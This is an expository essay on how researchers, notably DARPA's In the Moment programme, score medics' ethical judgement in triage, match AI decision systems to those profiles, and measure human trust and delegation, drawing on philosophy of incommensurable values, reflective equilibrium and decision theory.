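# Scoring Human Ethical Judgement for AI Decision Systems, and Measuring Trust in Machine Decisions

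## Difficult decisions and the meaning of trust in a machine

Researchers who score ethical judgement try to express how people make hard moral choices as numbers. Engineers then build decision systems to match those numbers, and psychologists test whether people trust the systems. The work draws on moral psychology, the study of trust in organisations and, more recently, large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Much of it concerns medical triage, the sorting of casualties when staff cannot treat them all at once.

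Suppose a bomb has gone off and a single medic reaches two casualties. A man has massive internal injuries and will probably die even with treatment. A woman is bleeding from the leg and will very likely live if the medic treats her now, but may die if she has to wait. Two experienced medics might disagree about this case. One would treat the woman because she is more likely to be saved, and the other would treat the man because he is closest to death. Neither has misjudged the injuries or forgotten any training. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) gave two-casualty choices to medics, nurses and emergency physicians. They describe the same two tendencies, which are to give scarce care where it saves the most lives, or to give it to whoever is in the gravest danger, even if fewer people survive.

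A difficult decision is one on which trusted experts often disagree and for which no agreed right answer exists. Most triage decisions are easier. *The German Version of the Manchester Triage System and Its Quality Criteria* tested a routine hospital scale and found that an expert and the care staff gave patients the same level of urgency in 97 per cent of cases. Disasters leave more room for dispute. *Sudden-Onset Disaster Mass-Casualty Incident Response* polled 62 international experts over three rounds. They agreed on 18 statements about triage and failed to agree on six; on life support before hospital, they agreed on eight and failed to agree on 17. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) recounts how, after the shooting at a Las Vegas concert in October 2017, one nearby hospital received more than 200 people with penetrating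 gunshot wounds, and a small team had to sort them within hours.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Engineers usually certify a machine by comparing its outputs with correct answers. They test an object-recognition system, for example, on photographs that people have labelled, which works because people agree on what a cat looks like. The percentage correct then helps a buyer decide whether to use the system. The case of the man and the woman has no answer key. If an examiner marks "treat the woman" as correct, a machine that sides with one experienced medic gets full marks and a machine that sides with the other gets none, and the difference reflects only who wrote the key. A majority vote among experts would show which choice is more common, but not whether it is right.

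Accuracy still matters, because a machine that misjudges how fast the woman is losing blood is wrong by a standard both medics accept. But no test of accuracy can certify the last step, which is choosing what to do given the facts. DARPA, the US military's research agency, concluded in *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), a call for research proposals, that "a different basis for trust must be found".

DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) set out a plan to assess machine decisions with a method from medical imaging. Radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in different places, so researchers check whether a program's line falls within the spread of the experts' lines. Those lines cluster because the experts are all looking for the same edge, which exists even when nobody can see it on the scan, but the two medics' choices have no comparable shared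 target. A machine whose choices fall within the experts' spread resembles the experts, and whether that is a reason to trust it depends on why anyone trusted the experts.

The programme that followed, In the Moment, began with this idea. DARPA announced it in March 2022 and asked for systems that could make difficult decisions with the human "off the loop", with no person approving or supervising each choice. DARPA envisaged two eventual uses: a triage system for soldiers with little medical training, modelled on a group of respected experts, and a system tailored to one field-hospital commander, who would probably answer for its decisions. DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) named the teams. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology would measure people, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research would build the machines, and CACI would run the evaluation.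 Two other institutions took on policy and ethics. Phase 1 dealt with triage in small military units, and DARPA had planned Phase 2 around mass-casualty events. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, Phase 2 began in April 2025 and extended the work to cyber defence, where decisions involve trade-offs between keeping data secret, intact and available.

### Attributes, probes and scores

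The two medics differ in a decision-maker attribute, a tendency that shapes a person's choices beyond skill and knowledge. In DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions*, the examples are a person's values, how much information an expert needs before deciding, and how the expert handles uncertainty. The agency adds that no standard list exists. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, worked with six:

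- protocol focus, or sticking to the rules even when an exception looks sensible
- fairness, or treating people alike whatever their group, identity or past actions
- risk aversion, or preferring the option whose outcomes vary less
- continuing care, or staying with the patient already under treatment
- moral desert, or favouring people who have behaved well
- utilitarianism, or seeking the best total outcome for the group

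To find out where a person stands on one of these attributes, researchers use a probe, which is a question within a scenario, usually a forced choice, designed to reveal that attribute. In a probe from Hu and colleagues, six wounded soldiers arrive at a field hospital where the doctor has one inexperienced assistant. The doctor can share all six patients with the assistant, which gives each patient a moderate chance. Or the doctor can treat three alone, which gives those three a high chance, and leave the other three to the assistant, which gives them a low chance.

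A person's or system's answers to many probes make up an attribute profile, a set of numbers or probability distributions that describe their attributes. An alignment score, typically between 0 and 1, measures how closely a system's profile matches that of a person or group. One way to calculate it is to measure the distance between two distributions. The score does not measure moral correctness, so a machine modelled on a medic who favours his own unit scores high by favouring that unit.

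*ALIGN* (2025) illustrates this with a demonstration in which a thief and the person who tried to stop him are both injured, the thief more seriously. The baseline system, which had no information about the target attributes, treated the thief first because of his wounds. When instructed to show high moral desert, the system treated the other person first and cited "moral merit". Each choice is one that some real medic would make.

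A profile may also fail to record what its owner, on reflection, thinks is right. A considered judgement is a moral judgement that a person still holds after reflection, with adequate information and without undue pressure. The medic who chose the dying man might say the next morning that she would do it again, or that she had been drawn to the worst wound in sight. In the Moment's probes tend to record the choice at the scene. DARPA asked for scenarios with "psychological fidelity", which engage the same mental processes and stresses as the real situation, and suggested creating them through time pressure, control over what people know and a limited set of choices. These conditions make the answers more lifelike, but they are nearly the opposite of the conditions for a considered judgement, so one score may not measure both that judgement and the choice at the scene.

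### Trust, and what people confuse with it

In the Moment took its definition of trust from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to the trusting party, and accepts being vulnerable whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Being able to predict what the other party will do is not enough for trust. For example, an employee who can predict that a boss will punish whoever brings bad news will keep quiet to avoid the punishment.

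Mayer and colleagues name three grounds on which people judge another party trustworthy: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a question about trust must specify what the other party is trusted to do. Benevolence is the other party's wish to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Someone who rejects the principle of profit at any cost would not credit a businessman with integrity for following it consistently. People also differ in their general readiness to trust. In the model, a person weighs the resulting trust against the perceived risk of the situation and acts if the trust is greater. The outcome then changes the person's view of the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity.

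Ability applies easily to a machine. Integrity applies in part, and decision-maker attributes seem to belong here, since a commander can ask whether a triage system follows principles she accepts. Benevolence is harder to apply because Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to a party that the trusting person perceives as acting with volition. They point out that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. They also observe that employees see more benevolence in a supervisor whose attitudes resemble their own. A machine built to resemble its user might likewise seem benevolent without having any goodwill.

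DARPA adopted the model with a change. It placed human attributes among the grounds of perceived trustworthiness, but it treated the alignment score as a stand-in for perceived risk. For Mayer and colleagues, perceived risk covers the stakes and the odds, apart from any relationship with the particular party. The alignment score measures how closely a machine resembles a commander, so it belongs with trustworthiness. This matters in practice because a high score does not measure how many lives depend on the next decision.

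Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make trust warranted, and a person can trust a system that lacks them. For example, a commander who has watched a smooth demonstration may trust a triage system that fails on burns. Questionnaires only partly capture this difference between trust and trustworthiness. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) has separate questions for trust in a technician and for the technician's expertise, integrity and benevolence. This is good practice, but the answers on expertise still record how expert the technician seems.

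Reliance means acting on a system's output, whatever one's attitude to the system. A nurse relies on a triage program she distrusts if she follows it because hospital rules require her to. People can also view a system favourably without acting on its output. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians preferred one AI model's visible reasoning in 265 cases, but ranked that model's answer first for acting on in only 153 of them (58 per cent).

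Delegation means handing over a decision before seeing what the other party will decide. A commander who switches a program on and goes into the operating theatre delegates to it, whereas a surgeon who reads its suggestion and accepts it relies on it. Smith and colleagues say that a person who delegates transfers authority and gives up some control, which brings delegation close to trust in action. In the Moment planned to test delegation by showing triage professionals the decisions of several unnamed decision-makers and asking to which they would delegate. DARPA's targets were for them to prefer the matched system to the baseline system 60 per cent of the time in Phase 1 and 85 per cent in Phase 2 (80 per cent elsewhere in the same call). These targets measure a preference between machines, but Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the measure as the share of human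 decisions that people delegate to AI, which would be a far larger achievement. A choice in such a test also puts no casualty at risk, and Mayer and colleagues insist that researchers measure risk-taking by what people do, not by what they are willing to do.

Trust is calibrated when it is high for systems that deserve it and low for those that do not. Where right answers exist, researchers can check calibration with a grid. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* compares whether physicians ranked the AI's answer first for reliance with whether that answer was correct. Physicians trusted too much if they ranked a wrong answer first, and too little if they passed over a right one. Without right answers, the grid's correctness labels cannot be assigned. DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) states a hope for AI that people are willing to trust "and not be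 foolish to do so". Whether trust is foolish is hard to judge in the case of the man and the woman, because it requires a standard other than accuracy.

### Reliability and validity

Similarity to a trusted expert can serve as that standard only if researchers can measure it, and any measurement must pass two tests. The first is reliability, which means getting the same answer on repetition. In *Reliability of Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS)*, ten nurses in Saudi Arabia made 1,600 judgements of urgency on written cases. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.87 between nurses' first and repeat judgements of the same cases. Between senior and junior nurses it was 0.63, or 0.77 on a version that gives part credit for near misses. A method for measuring attributes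 needs the same pattern, with people's answers closer to their own earlier answers than to other people's, because otherwise the profile only shows how someone answered on a particular day.

Validity means measuring what one intends to measure, and a perfectly repeatable answer can lack it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the six soldiers has a 50 per cent chance of survival if the doctor shares all the patients, whereas three have a 90 per cent chance and three have 10 per cent if the doctor divides them. Three survive on average under either plan. But if the patients' fates are independent, the variance in the number of survivors is 6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5 for sharing and 6 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.54 for dividing. Dividing is therefore the more cautious plan, and Hu and colleagues label it high risk aversion. A doctor might instead share the patients because she thinks every soldier deserves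 the same chance. She may give that answer every time, and it will count as low risk aversion even though her reason is fairness. The scenario's author assigned the label and at least one other researcher reviewed it, which establishes what choosing the option should indicate but not why a particular doctor chooses it.

It is unclear whether the alignment score captures ethical judgement or only a habit of answering probes, and whether it predicts warranted trust. DARPA set targets for the score's correlation with people's answers on a trust scale: 0.3 in Phase 1 and 0.5 in Phase 2. But the score could meet those targets among people who trust whoever agrees with them, and their trust might still be misplaced.

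## What a number for ethical judgement assumes, and when it would justify delegation

Correlating an alignment score with trust makes sense only if the score is a meaningful number. That depends on the scale it uses and on whether people's values can be placed on such a scale at all.

### Orders, units and weights

A medic who can tell which of two casualties is nearer to death, and which would gain more from treatment, has two orderings. She can use any numbers for each ordering, as long as the casualty with more of the quality gets the larger one. To weigh one quality against the other, she also needs the differences between the numbers to be meaningful, as they are on the Celsius scale, where the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. Baron (1988), in *Utility, exchange, and commensurability*, a defence of utilitarian reasoning, lists two separate assumptions, that outcomes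 fall in an order and that the differences between outcomes do too, even when they concern separate people or areas of life.

A ranking is enough when one option is best on every value. When values conflict, as they do for the man and the woman after the bombing, engineers usually compute a weighted total. They score each option on each value, multiply each score by that value's weight, and add the results. The table uses invented scores and a weight of 0.5 for each value.

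| Scale | Treat first | Benefit from treatment | Nearness to death | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Woman | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| First | Man | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Second | Woman | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Second | Man | 6 | 8 | 7.0 |

On both scales, the woman scores higher on benefit and the man scores higher on nearness to death. The woman ranks first overall on the first scale and the man does on the second, but a medic who has supplied only those two rankings has no reason to prefer either scale.

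Physical units help a little. Benefit could be the rise in a casualty's probability of survival, and nearness to death could be the probability of dying within the hour. Differences on each scale then mean something, but adding the scores still requires an exchange rate between benefit and danger. The weights set that rate, and they depend on the units. Switching one scale from fractions to percentages means dividing its weight by 100 to keep the same ranking. So a weight of 0.5 doesn't show how much a value matters unless one also knows the scale it multiplies.

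Attribute profiles have the same weakness. Suppose a commander scores 0.5 on moral desert and 0.5 on risk aversion. System X scores 0.6 and 0.8, and system Y scores 0.75 and 0.6. The gaps add up to 0.4 for X and 0.35 for Y, so Y is the closer match. But if the moral desert scale only shows order, a researcher could just as well score Y at 0.9 instead of 0.75. Y's total gap is then 0.5, and X is closer.

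Profile numbers are often real proportions, the share of probes answered in a certain way, but they depend on which probes the researchers wrote. If the researchers add ten scenarios in which the undeserving casualty is barely hurt, most people's moral desert figure will rise, and some people's will rise more than others'. A drafting decision made for non-moral reasons can therefore determine which of two systems wins a contest.

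### Whether every pair of options has a ranking

Some philosophers deny that there is a right exchange rate between values, while a defender of weighted totals could argue that it exists but is hard to find. These philosophers use the word "incommensurable" for two different claims. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, calls values incommensurable when no common unit measures them. Such values can still be ranked. For example, a lifetime achievement adds more to a person's well-being than a slice of apple pie, though nobody could state how many units more. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), made the stronger claim that for some pairs of options, neither is better and the two are not equal.

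Raz's claim is the more damaging one for scores, and he had a test for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells his example of a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would beat the musical one, and it does not seem to. Chang calls this the Small Improvement Argument. For the two casualties it would run as follows:

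1. Treating the woman is neither better nor worse than treating the man.
2. Treating the woman would be slightly better if her chance of survival with treatment were 91 per cent instead of 90.
3. Even at 91 per cent, treating her is not better than treating the man.
4. If the original options were equally good, one could swap one for the other in any comparison, and step 3 would be false. So they are not equally good.

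No assignment of single numbers can represent the views of a medic who accepts the first three steps. Two numbers are either equal or one is larger, and if they are equal, the slightest improvement breaks the tie.

Chang answers the objection that the medic is simply unsure which option is better with cases in which the chooser's own judgement settles which option is better. A diner who tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie may find neither tastier, and may still find neither tastier after someone adds whipped cream to the pie, despite lacking no information. A more serious case is a patient choosing between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year. These cases are persuasive, but a medic has no such authority over which life to save. For choices like hers, Chang argues that people can be certain enough for practical purposes that neither option is better and that the two are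 not equal. This is harder to accept when the stakes are high, and Chang concedes that higher stakes make such certainty harder to reach.

Other critics think the puzzle comes from vagueness. John Broome has defended the view that "better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and that in these cases it is indeterminate which of the usual relations holds. The dispute matters much less to anyone building an alignment score than it does to philosophers. If Raz is right, no exchange rate between saving the most lives and helping the worst off is correct, and if Broome is right, no precise rate is. There is a single true set of weights for researchers to find only if the puzzle comes from ignorance.

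Chang thinks the options can still be compared, because they can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her argument about the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields differ too much for them to be exactly equal. But a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, could start with Michelangelo and end with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. One small step along the line could hardly make comparison impossible, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

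### What a machine should do with a hard choice

In recent years Chang has applied this to AI. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she said that "our entire landscape of normativity is wrong" because ethics, law and economics all assume only three relations. In *Human in the Loop!*, she proposes that machines that decide for people should recognise when options are on a par, and that a human should enter the process at that point. She holds that a coin toss may settle a choice between uncertain or incomparable options, but never between options on a par. This claim is contentious. On another view, a choice is justified as long as no alternative is better, so a medic could treat either casualty with a clear conscience.

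Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, agrees with Chang that current systems miss hard choices, but objects that she specifies neither the kind of AI she means nor the harm that follows. Wang argues that a system that optimises by maximising a weighted total has to treat every pair of options as ranked or equal. The main alternative is to list the Pareto front, which is all the options where no value could improve without a loss to another. But that list would include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, even though the choice between them is not hard.

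As a remedy, Wang suggests that a system could contain several sets of weights, each a permissible way of balancing the values. If the same option scores highest under every set, the system prefers it. If the sets conflict, and a small improvement to one option does not resolve the conflict, the choice is hard. Wang has not built such a system, and the proposal leaves open who decides which weights are permissible. For triage, the weights could come from the experts themselves, so that the system would flag cases on which respected medics disagree.

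After flagging a case, the system still has to act. *The Specification Trap* (2025) lists three options: apply some weighting after all, break the tie arbitrarily, or ask a human. In the Moment was meant for situations where no human is available, and Wang concedes that handing back every hard choice would defeat the purpose of automation where decisions are fast, including in military uses. A system that operates without a human will therefore have to use weights or an arbitrary rule, whatever the truth about values. The question is what would justify those weights.

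### The argument from everyday trade-offs

A common argument that different kinds of value can be compared is that people already compare them. Someone who turns down a job to stay near a partner has compared a career with a relationship. Baron writes that "we make inter-domain comparisons all the time through our decisions". He thinks much of the apparent impossibility comes from badly specified examples. Choosing between giving $50 to charity and going out to dinner seems impossible until we know which charity it is, how needy it is and how long it has been since the last dinner out. He adds that people can compare a difference in brightness with a difference in loudness, if they make enough judgements for the variation to average out.

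Baron also has a test for people who claim that one value outranks all others. Suppose an opponent of abortion has a wife who needs treatment for a dangerous brain infection, and the treatment raises the risk of miscarriage by 0.00001. If he agrees to it, he has accepted a trade-off. The test works well against absolute priorities but less well against Raz, who claimed that neither companionship nor money is better than the other and that they are not equal. A person can hold that view and still have to choose between them.

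Beckerman and Pasek (1997), in *Plural Values and Environmental Valuation*, argue that people's ability to choose between options doesn't prove that the options share a measure. People can rank two things without any unit, as when someone thinks Picasso a better painter than Klee. Their subject is surveys that ask what people would pay to protect a landscape. They quote Brian Barry's report that in some surveys up to half of respondents became very angry when the interviewer asked how much money they would accept for damage to the environment, and that some threw the interviewer out.

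Anger of this kind is weak evidence that the values have no common measure, because it depends on how someone describes the trade. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, found that people responded with moral outrage to trade-offs that put a price on sacred values. But Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept the same trade-offs when someone presents them as routine or tragic. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, discusses Raz's similar observation that most people would refuse cash to end a friendship, yet many move away from a friend for a better-paid job. Raz thought that being a friend requires judging friendship and money incommensurable. Chang replies that someone can judge a friendship to be worth more than a dollar and still be a friend.

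The argument from choice establishes less than Baron suggests. If a medic's choices are consistent enough, a researcher can calculate weights that would reproduce them. These weights summarise her choices, but she may not have used them to decide, and she might not endorse them if she saw them. Wang points out that the same recorded choice can come about in at least three ways: the person preferred that option, found the two options incommensurable and picked one, or found the choice hard and deliberated until she formed a preference.

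Forced-choice probes make this worse. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the same criticism of the data companies use to align AI systems, which nearly always come from people who had to pick one of two answers and could not reply that the two were incomparable. A probe could offer that reply, but Wang doubts that it would help much, since few respondents can tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty without training. Repeating the probe with a small improvement to one option would avoid this problem, because respondents can show that the improvement made no difference without knowing any philosophical terms.

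Cost-effectiveness analysts in health care face the same difficulty. Herlitz, writing in *Cost Effectiveness and Resource Allocation* in 2025, says they can either report several dimensions and give up the single figure, or keep the single figure and accept that it will fail to reflect the actual values. The second option is reasonable as long as everyone remembers that the figure has this limitation.

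### Judgement after reflection

A profile of a medic's choices may miss her considered judgements. The concept of a considered judgement comes from John Rawls, whose early aim, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, was to describe a general method of moral decision making. His first article, "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951), begins much as an attribute researcher might. Rawls picks competent judges by traits such as intelligence, knowledge and sympathy, without looking at the verdicts they reach. He then collects their considered judgements and looks for principles that would reproduce them.

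Fitting the judgements is only Rawls's first test of a principle. Competent judges must also come to accept it after free criticism and discussion. A judge who sees that a good principle conflicts with a considered judgement may sometimes give up the judgement and keep the principle. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls called the end point of this mutual adjustment between principles and judgements reflective equilibrium. He also set aside judgements made when people are upset or frightened.

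Suppose the medic treats the dying man and explains that the worst off should come first. A colleague asks whether she would treat a casualty who will die whatever anyone does while three others bleed to death waiting. She would not, so she limits her principle to casualties whom treatment can save. She then reconsiders the dying man, whose massive internal injuries would probably have killed him even with treatment, and decides that she should have treated the woman. She has used one judgement to revise her principle, and the revised principle to change another judgement. An attribute profile taken before the conversation would have matched a machine to a view she no longer holds. Surveys can measure how often people's stated moral preferences change, but the theory gives reason to expect that some changes are improvements and not noise.

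Richard Brandt objected that someone who applies reflective equilibrium to prejudices may only reshuffle them. Two careful medics could also reach different judgements, so the method does not supply the correct answers that difficult decisions lack. It does suggest a better target for alignment, namely the profile a person would still endorse after seeing it and arguing about it.

Considered judgement can still be a useful target in emergencies, when people have no time to reflect. Baron uses the philosopher R. M. Hare's distinction between critical thinking, in which people work out which rules are worth having, and intuitive thinking, in which they follow those rules, especially where they are likely to miscalculate. A medic can decide calmly in advance which rule she wants to follow in a crisis. Her considered judgement is then about the rule, and her choices at the scene are evidence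 of whether she manages to keep to it.

### From what experts do to what they ought to do

David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. People can make the same move when they interpret alignment scores. If all 50 surgeons in a study treated their own unit's wounded first, a machine that did the same would score perfectly. Concluding that the machine acts rightly requires a further premise, such as that whatever these surgeons agree on is right. A wounded prisoner could dispute that premise by citing the First Geneva Convention of 1949, which permits only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment.

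There are two plausible candidates for the missing premise. The first is that experts are good at detecting what is right. Nobody can check this as they could check a radiologist's reading of a scan, so the claim rests on the experts' general good sense and the reasons they can give. The second is that a commander has the authority to set priorities within the law and must answer for them, so whoever acts in her place should act as she would. This premise does not require her to be right, and it seems the better justification for a system tailored to one person.

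It does not carry over easily to a system modelled on a group. Suppose half the experts score 0.1 on moral desert and half score 0.9. The average is 0.5, which no expert holds, and a system built to match it would be equally far from all of them. If the system applies the 0.5 by favouring the deserving casualty half the time, it will also treat like cases differently, and both camps would object to that. A distribution of the scores would at least show that there are two camps.

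Averaging can also reverse a majority. Suppose three medics agree that the man should go first if and only if two conditions hold: he can still be saved, and danger should outrank benefit. The first medic accepts both conditions and would treat the man first. The second thinks he can be saved but puts benefit first. The third puts danger first but thinks he is beyond saving. Two of the three would therefore treat the woman first. But two of the three accept each condition taken separately, so a system assembled condition by condition would treat the man first. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and no weighting of the medics eliminates it in general.

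An average also hides whether experts disagree with each other or are all unsure what to prefer. As Wang notes, experts could all agree that several ways of weighing the values are permissible. When forced to choose, they might still split evenly, just as experts who think each other wrong might.

### When delegation is worth it

It can still make sense to hand a decision to an imperfectly matched machine. People often delegate to imperfect matches, as when they let a financial adviser invest their savings despite charging a fee they would prefer not to pay. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026, in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference) sets out when this is rational. In the paper, the principal is the person who might delegate, and the agent is the system. Whether to delegate depends on how closely the agent's values match the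 principal's, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach, meaning the acts and problems to which it has access. The principal is uncertain about all three.

They start with a principal who would delegate any problem to the agent. Kevin Dorst and colleagues (2021) had already proved that, when the two share the same values, the principal would do this if and only if she totally trusts the agent's estimates. Total trust means that, for any quantity X and any threshold t, if she learns that the agent expects X to be at least t, she will expect it to be at least t too. For example, if she learns that a triage system's expected number of survivors among ten casualties is at least six, hers must become at least six too.

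The condition is stricter when values may differ. Herrmann and colleagues consider an agent that is certain of its own beliefs and values. They prove, under some structural assumptions, that the principal should delegate every problem only if the agent shares every strict preference between acts that she would have after learning everything about how it thinks. A single exception among the possible problems rules out delegating them all, because that problem could be the one that comes up.

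Restricting the range changes the result. In one example, the principal knows that she will be offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, but she doesn't yet know its price. She puts the chance of rain at 50 per cent. The agent will forecast either 60 or 40 per cent, and she believes it is so underconfident that rain is certain when it forecasts 60 and impossible when it forecasts 40. She should let the agent choose, whatever the price. At 55 cents, for instance, she would decline the ticket, whereas she believes the agent would buy it exactly when it will rain. She would still disagree with the agent at some prices, such as 90 cents, where it would decline even after forecasting 60 per cent, though she would buy if she knew that forecast.

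For problems that the principal cannot foresee individually, the framework uses a score equal to the average size of the agent's errors, both bad gambles accepted and good ones refused, minus the average gain from good gambles accepted. A lower score is better. The principal compares the agent's score on the problems it would meet with her own score on the problems she would meet.

Reach matters when the two sets of problems differ. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each may open boxes with uncertain contents. Alice can open three boxes with average payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67, and leaves the last one shut. Bob can open those and two better ones, worth 2.5 and 5 on average. Lower scores are better, so Alice, who scores −0.11, should delegate to Bob, who scores −1.57. The plain average payoffs also favour delegation, at 0.67 for Alice and 1.9 for Bob. Alice would still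 do better by delegating if Bob kept a fee of 1 per box, even though the fee would make him a misaligned agent.

Under the scoring rule, refusing a good gamble raises the score as an error and also forfeits a gain, but refusing a bad gamble earns no credit. Cautious agents therefore look worse under this rule than they would on average payoff when the two sets of problems differ. Average payoff would be the safer measure in triage, where refusing a risky operation can be right.

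Suppose a medic judges the facts correctly 70 per cent of the time and always applies her own priorities, while a system judges the facts correctly 90 per cent of the time and applies her priorities in 85 per cent of cases. If a good decision needs both, and the two kinds of success are independent, the system decides well in 76.5 per cent of cases (0.90 × 0.85), compared with her 70 per cent. It would do better than her as long as it applied her priorities in more than about 78 per cent of cases (0.70 / 0.90). Even if the system's two kinds of error never overlapped, which is the worst case, it would still decide well in 75 per cent of cases.

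Other assumptions matter much more, including the assumption that every bad decision is equally bad. In 100 cases the medic makes 30 factual errors, while the system makes 10 and departs from her priorities 15 times. If she considers each departure k times as bad as a factual error, the system's weighted total is 10 + 15k, which exceeds her 30 when k is above 1.33. So she should keep the decision if she considers acting against her priorities more than a third worse than misreading an injury.

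The figures also favour the system because the facts in this example are so uncertain. In many difficult decisions, everybody agrees about the injuries. If the medic is right about the facts 98 per cent of the time and the system 99 per cent, the medic scores 0.98 and the system 0.84, so the figures no longer support delegation. However, an exhausted medic may fail to apply her own priorities, which would strengthen the case for delegation. If she applies them in only 90 per cent of the original cases, her score drops from 0.70 to 0.63.

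The two-way comparison leaves out a third option, in which the medic takes the system's assessment of the facts and sets the priorities herself. This would score 0.90 if she used the assessment perfectly, higher than either of the other options. The argument for handing over the whole decision therefore depends on her being absent or out of time, or on people making poor use of machine advice.

A deeper difficulty in applying this to the man and the woman is that Herrmann and colleagues assume principal and agent both maximise expected utility. They acknowledge that this rarely holds in practice, and defend it as a benchmark. It is a good benchmark for someone who ranks every pair of outcomes. But if Raz or Chang is right, a medic facing a difficult decision has no complete ranking for the agent to match, and the 15 per cent of cases in which the system departs from her priorities may include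 some in which she had no settled priority.

### Trusting a machine or relying on it

Even if the calculation favours delegation, some philosophers would still deny that the commander who switches the system on trusts it. The argument goes back to Annette Baier's "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), which describes trust as accepting vulnerability to another's possible but unexpected ill will. Baier distinguishes this from reliance, which can be disappointed but not betrayed. Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk, but if he slept in one day he would not have betrayed them, because they had relied on his habits and not on his goodwill towards them.

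Mark Ryan applied this line of thought to AI in "In AI We Trust" (2020), partly in response to the European Commission's expert group, which had adopted "trustworthy AI" as its slogan. Ryan grants that AI can satisfy a rational account of trust, on which one party predicts that another will perform, but he thinks this account describes reliance rather than trust. Fuller accounts require the trusted party to act from goodwill or to be answerable for what it does, and a machine meets neither requirement. He thinks people should instead trust those who build and deploy the system.

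"Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence" (2021), by Alon Jacovi and colleagues, keeps vulnerability in its definition of trust but drops goodwill. Under this definition, a person trusts a system when she accepts vulnerability to its actions and expects it to uphold a particular contract, such as working equally well for all patients. Her trust is warranted when it results from the system's actual ability to uphold the contract, so that it would fall if the ability did. Researchers can test this by degrading a system and seeing whether people's trust drops.

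Ryan and Jacovi and colleagues disagree partly about what "trust" means. If it means willingness to be vulnerable, and the other party need not act by choice, then people can trust machines, as Jacovi and colleagues hold. Ryan could accept every experiment that uses this definition and call the results findings about reliance. "Choose as this commander would" could be one of Jacovi's contracts, and an alignment score would then be evidence of whether the system keeps it. The score would not show whether the contract is worth having. The surgeons, for example, all favoured their own unit, and a system aligned with them would favour it too.

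The rest of the disagreement is about who answers for a decision, which no definition settles. Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, traces "responsibility" to a Latin root meaning to pledge in return, and argues that it is a relation between people that legal and technical requirements on a system do not capture. Her subject is weapons, but the point also applies to triage. When a family asks why their son had to wait, a medic can give her reasons, defend them or admit that she was wrong. A commander who delegated the decision can explain why she relied on the system, but she may know no more than the family about why it chose the other man.

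## Surveys of moral choices, and whether the answers hold

Few medics could say how much weight they give each of their values, so researchers seldom ask them directly. Instead, they show people pairs of options, ask which one they would choose, and calculate the weights that best reproduce the answers. Most of these surveys have dealt with self-driving cars, kidney allocation and food donations, and most have questioned the public instead of experts. A survey about casualties would use the same method and have the same main weakness, which is that people may answer differently when asked again.

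### From paired choices to weights

The usual tool is the logistic choice model. Suppose a survey asks which of two patients, A and B, should get the only available kidney. The model gives the probability that a respondent picks A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (xA − xB)))

Here xA and xB are lists of numbers describing the two patients, such as the decades of life each would gain and the number of children each supports, and w is a list of weights, one per feature. The dot means multiplying each difference between the patients by its weight and adding the results to get a single weighted difference. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. When the weighted difference is 0, the respondent is equally likely to pick either patient. The chance of picking A is 73 per cent when the weighted difference is 1, and 88 per cent when it is 2.

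In an invented example, a respondent sees 100 pairs of patients who are alike except that A would gain one more decade of life than B. She picks A 73 times. In another 100 pairs, the only difference is that A has one more child, and she picks A 62 times. Each weight is the natural logarithm of the odds that she picks A, which gives about 1.0 per decade (ln(73/27)) and about 0.5 per child (ln(62/38)). One decade therefore counts about as much to her as two children.

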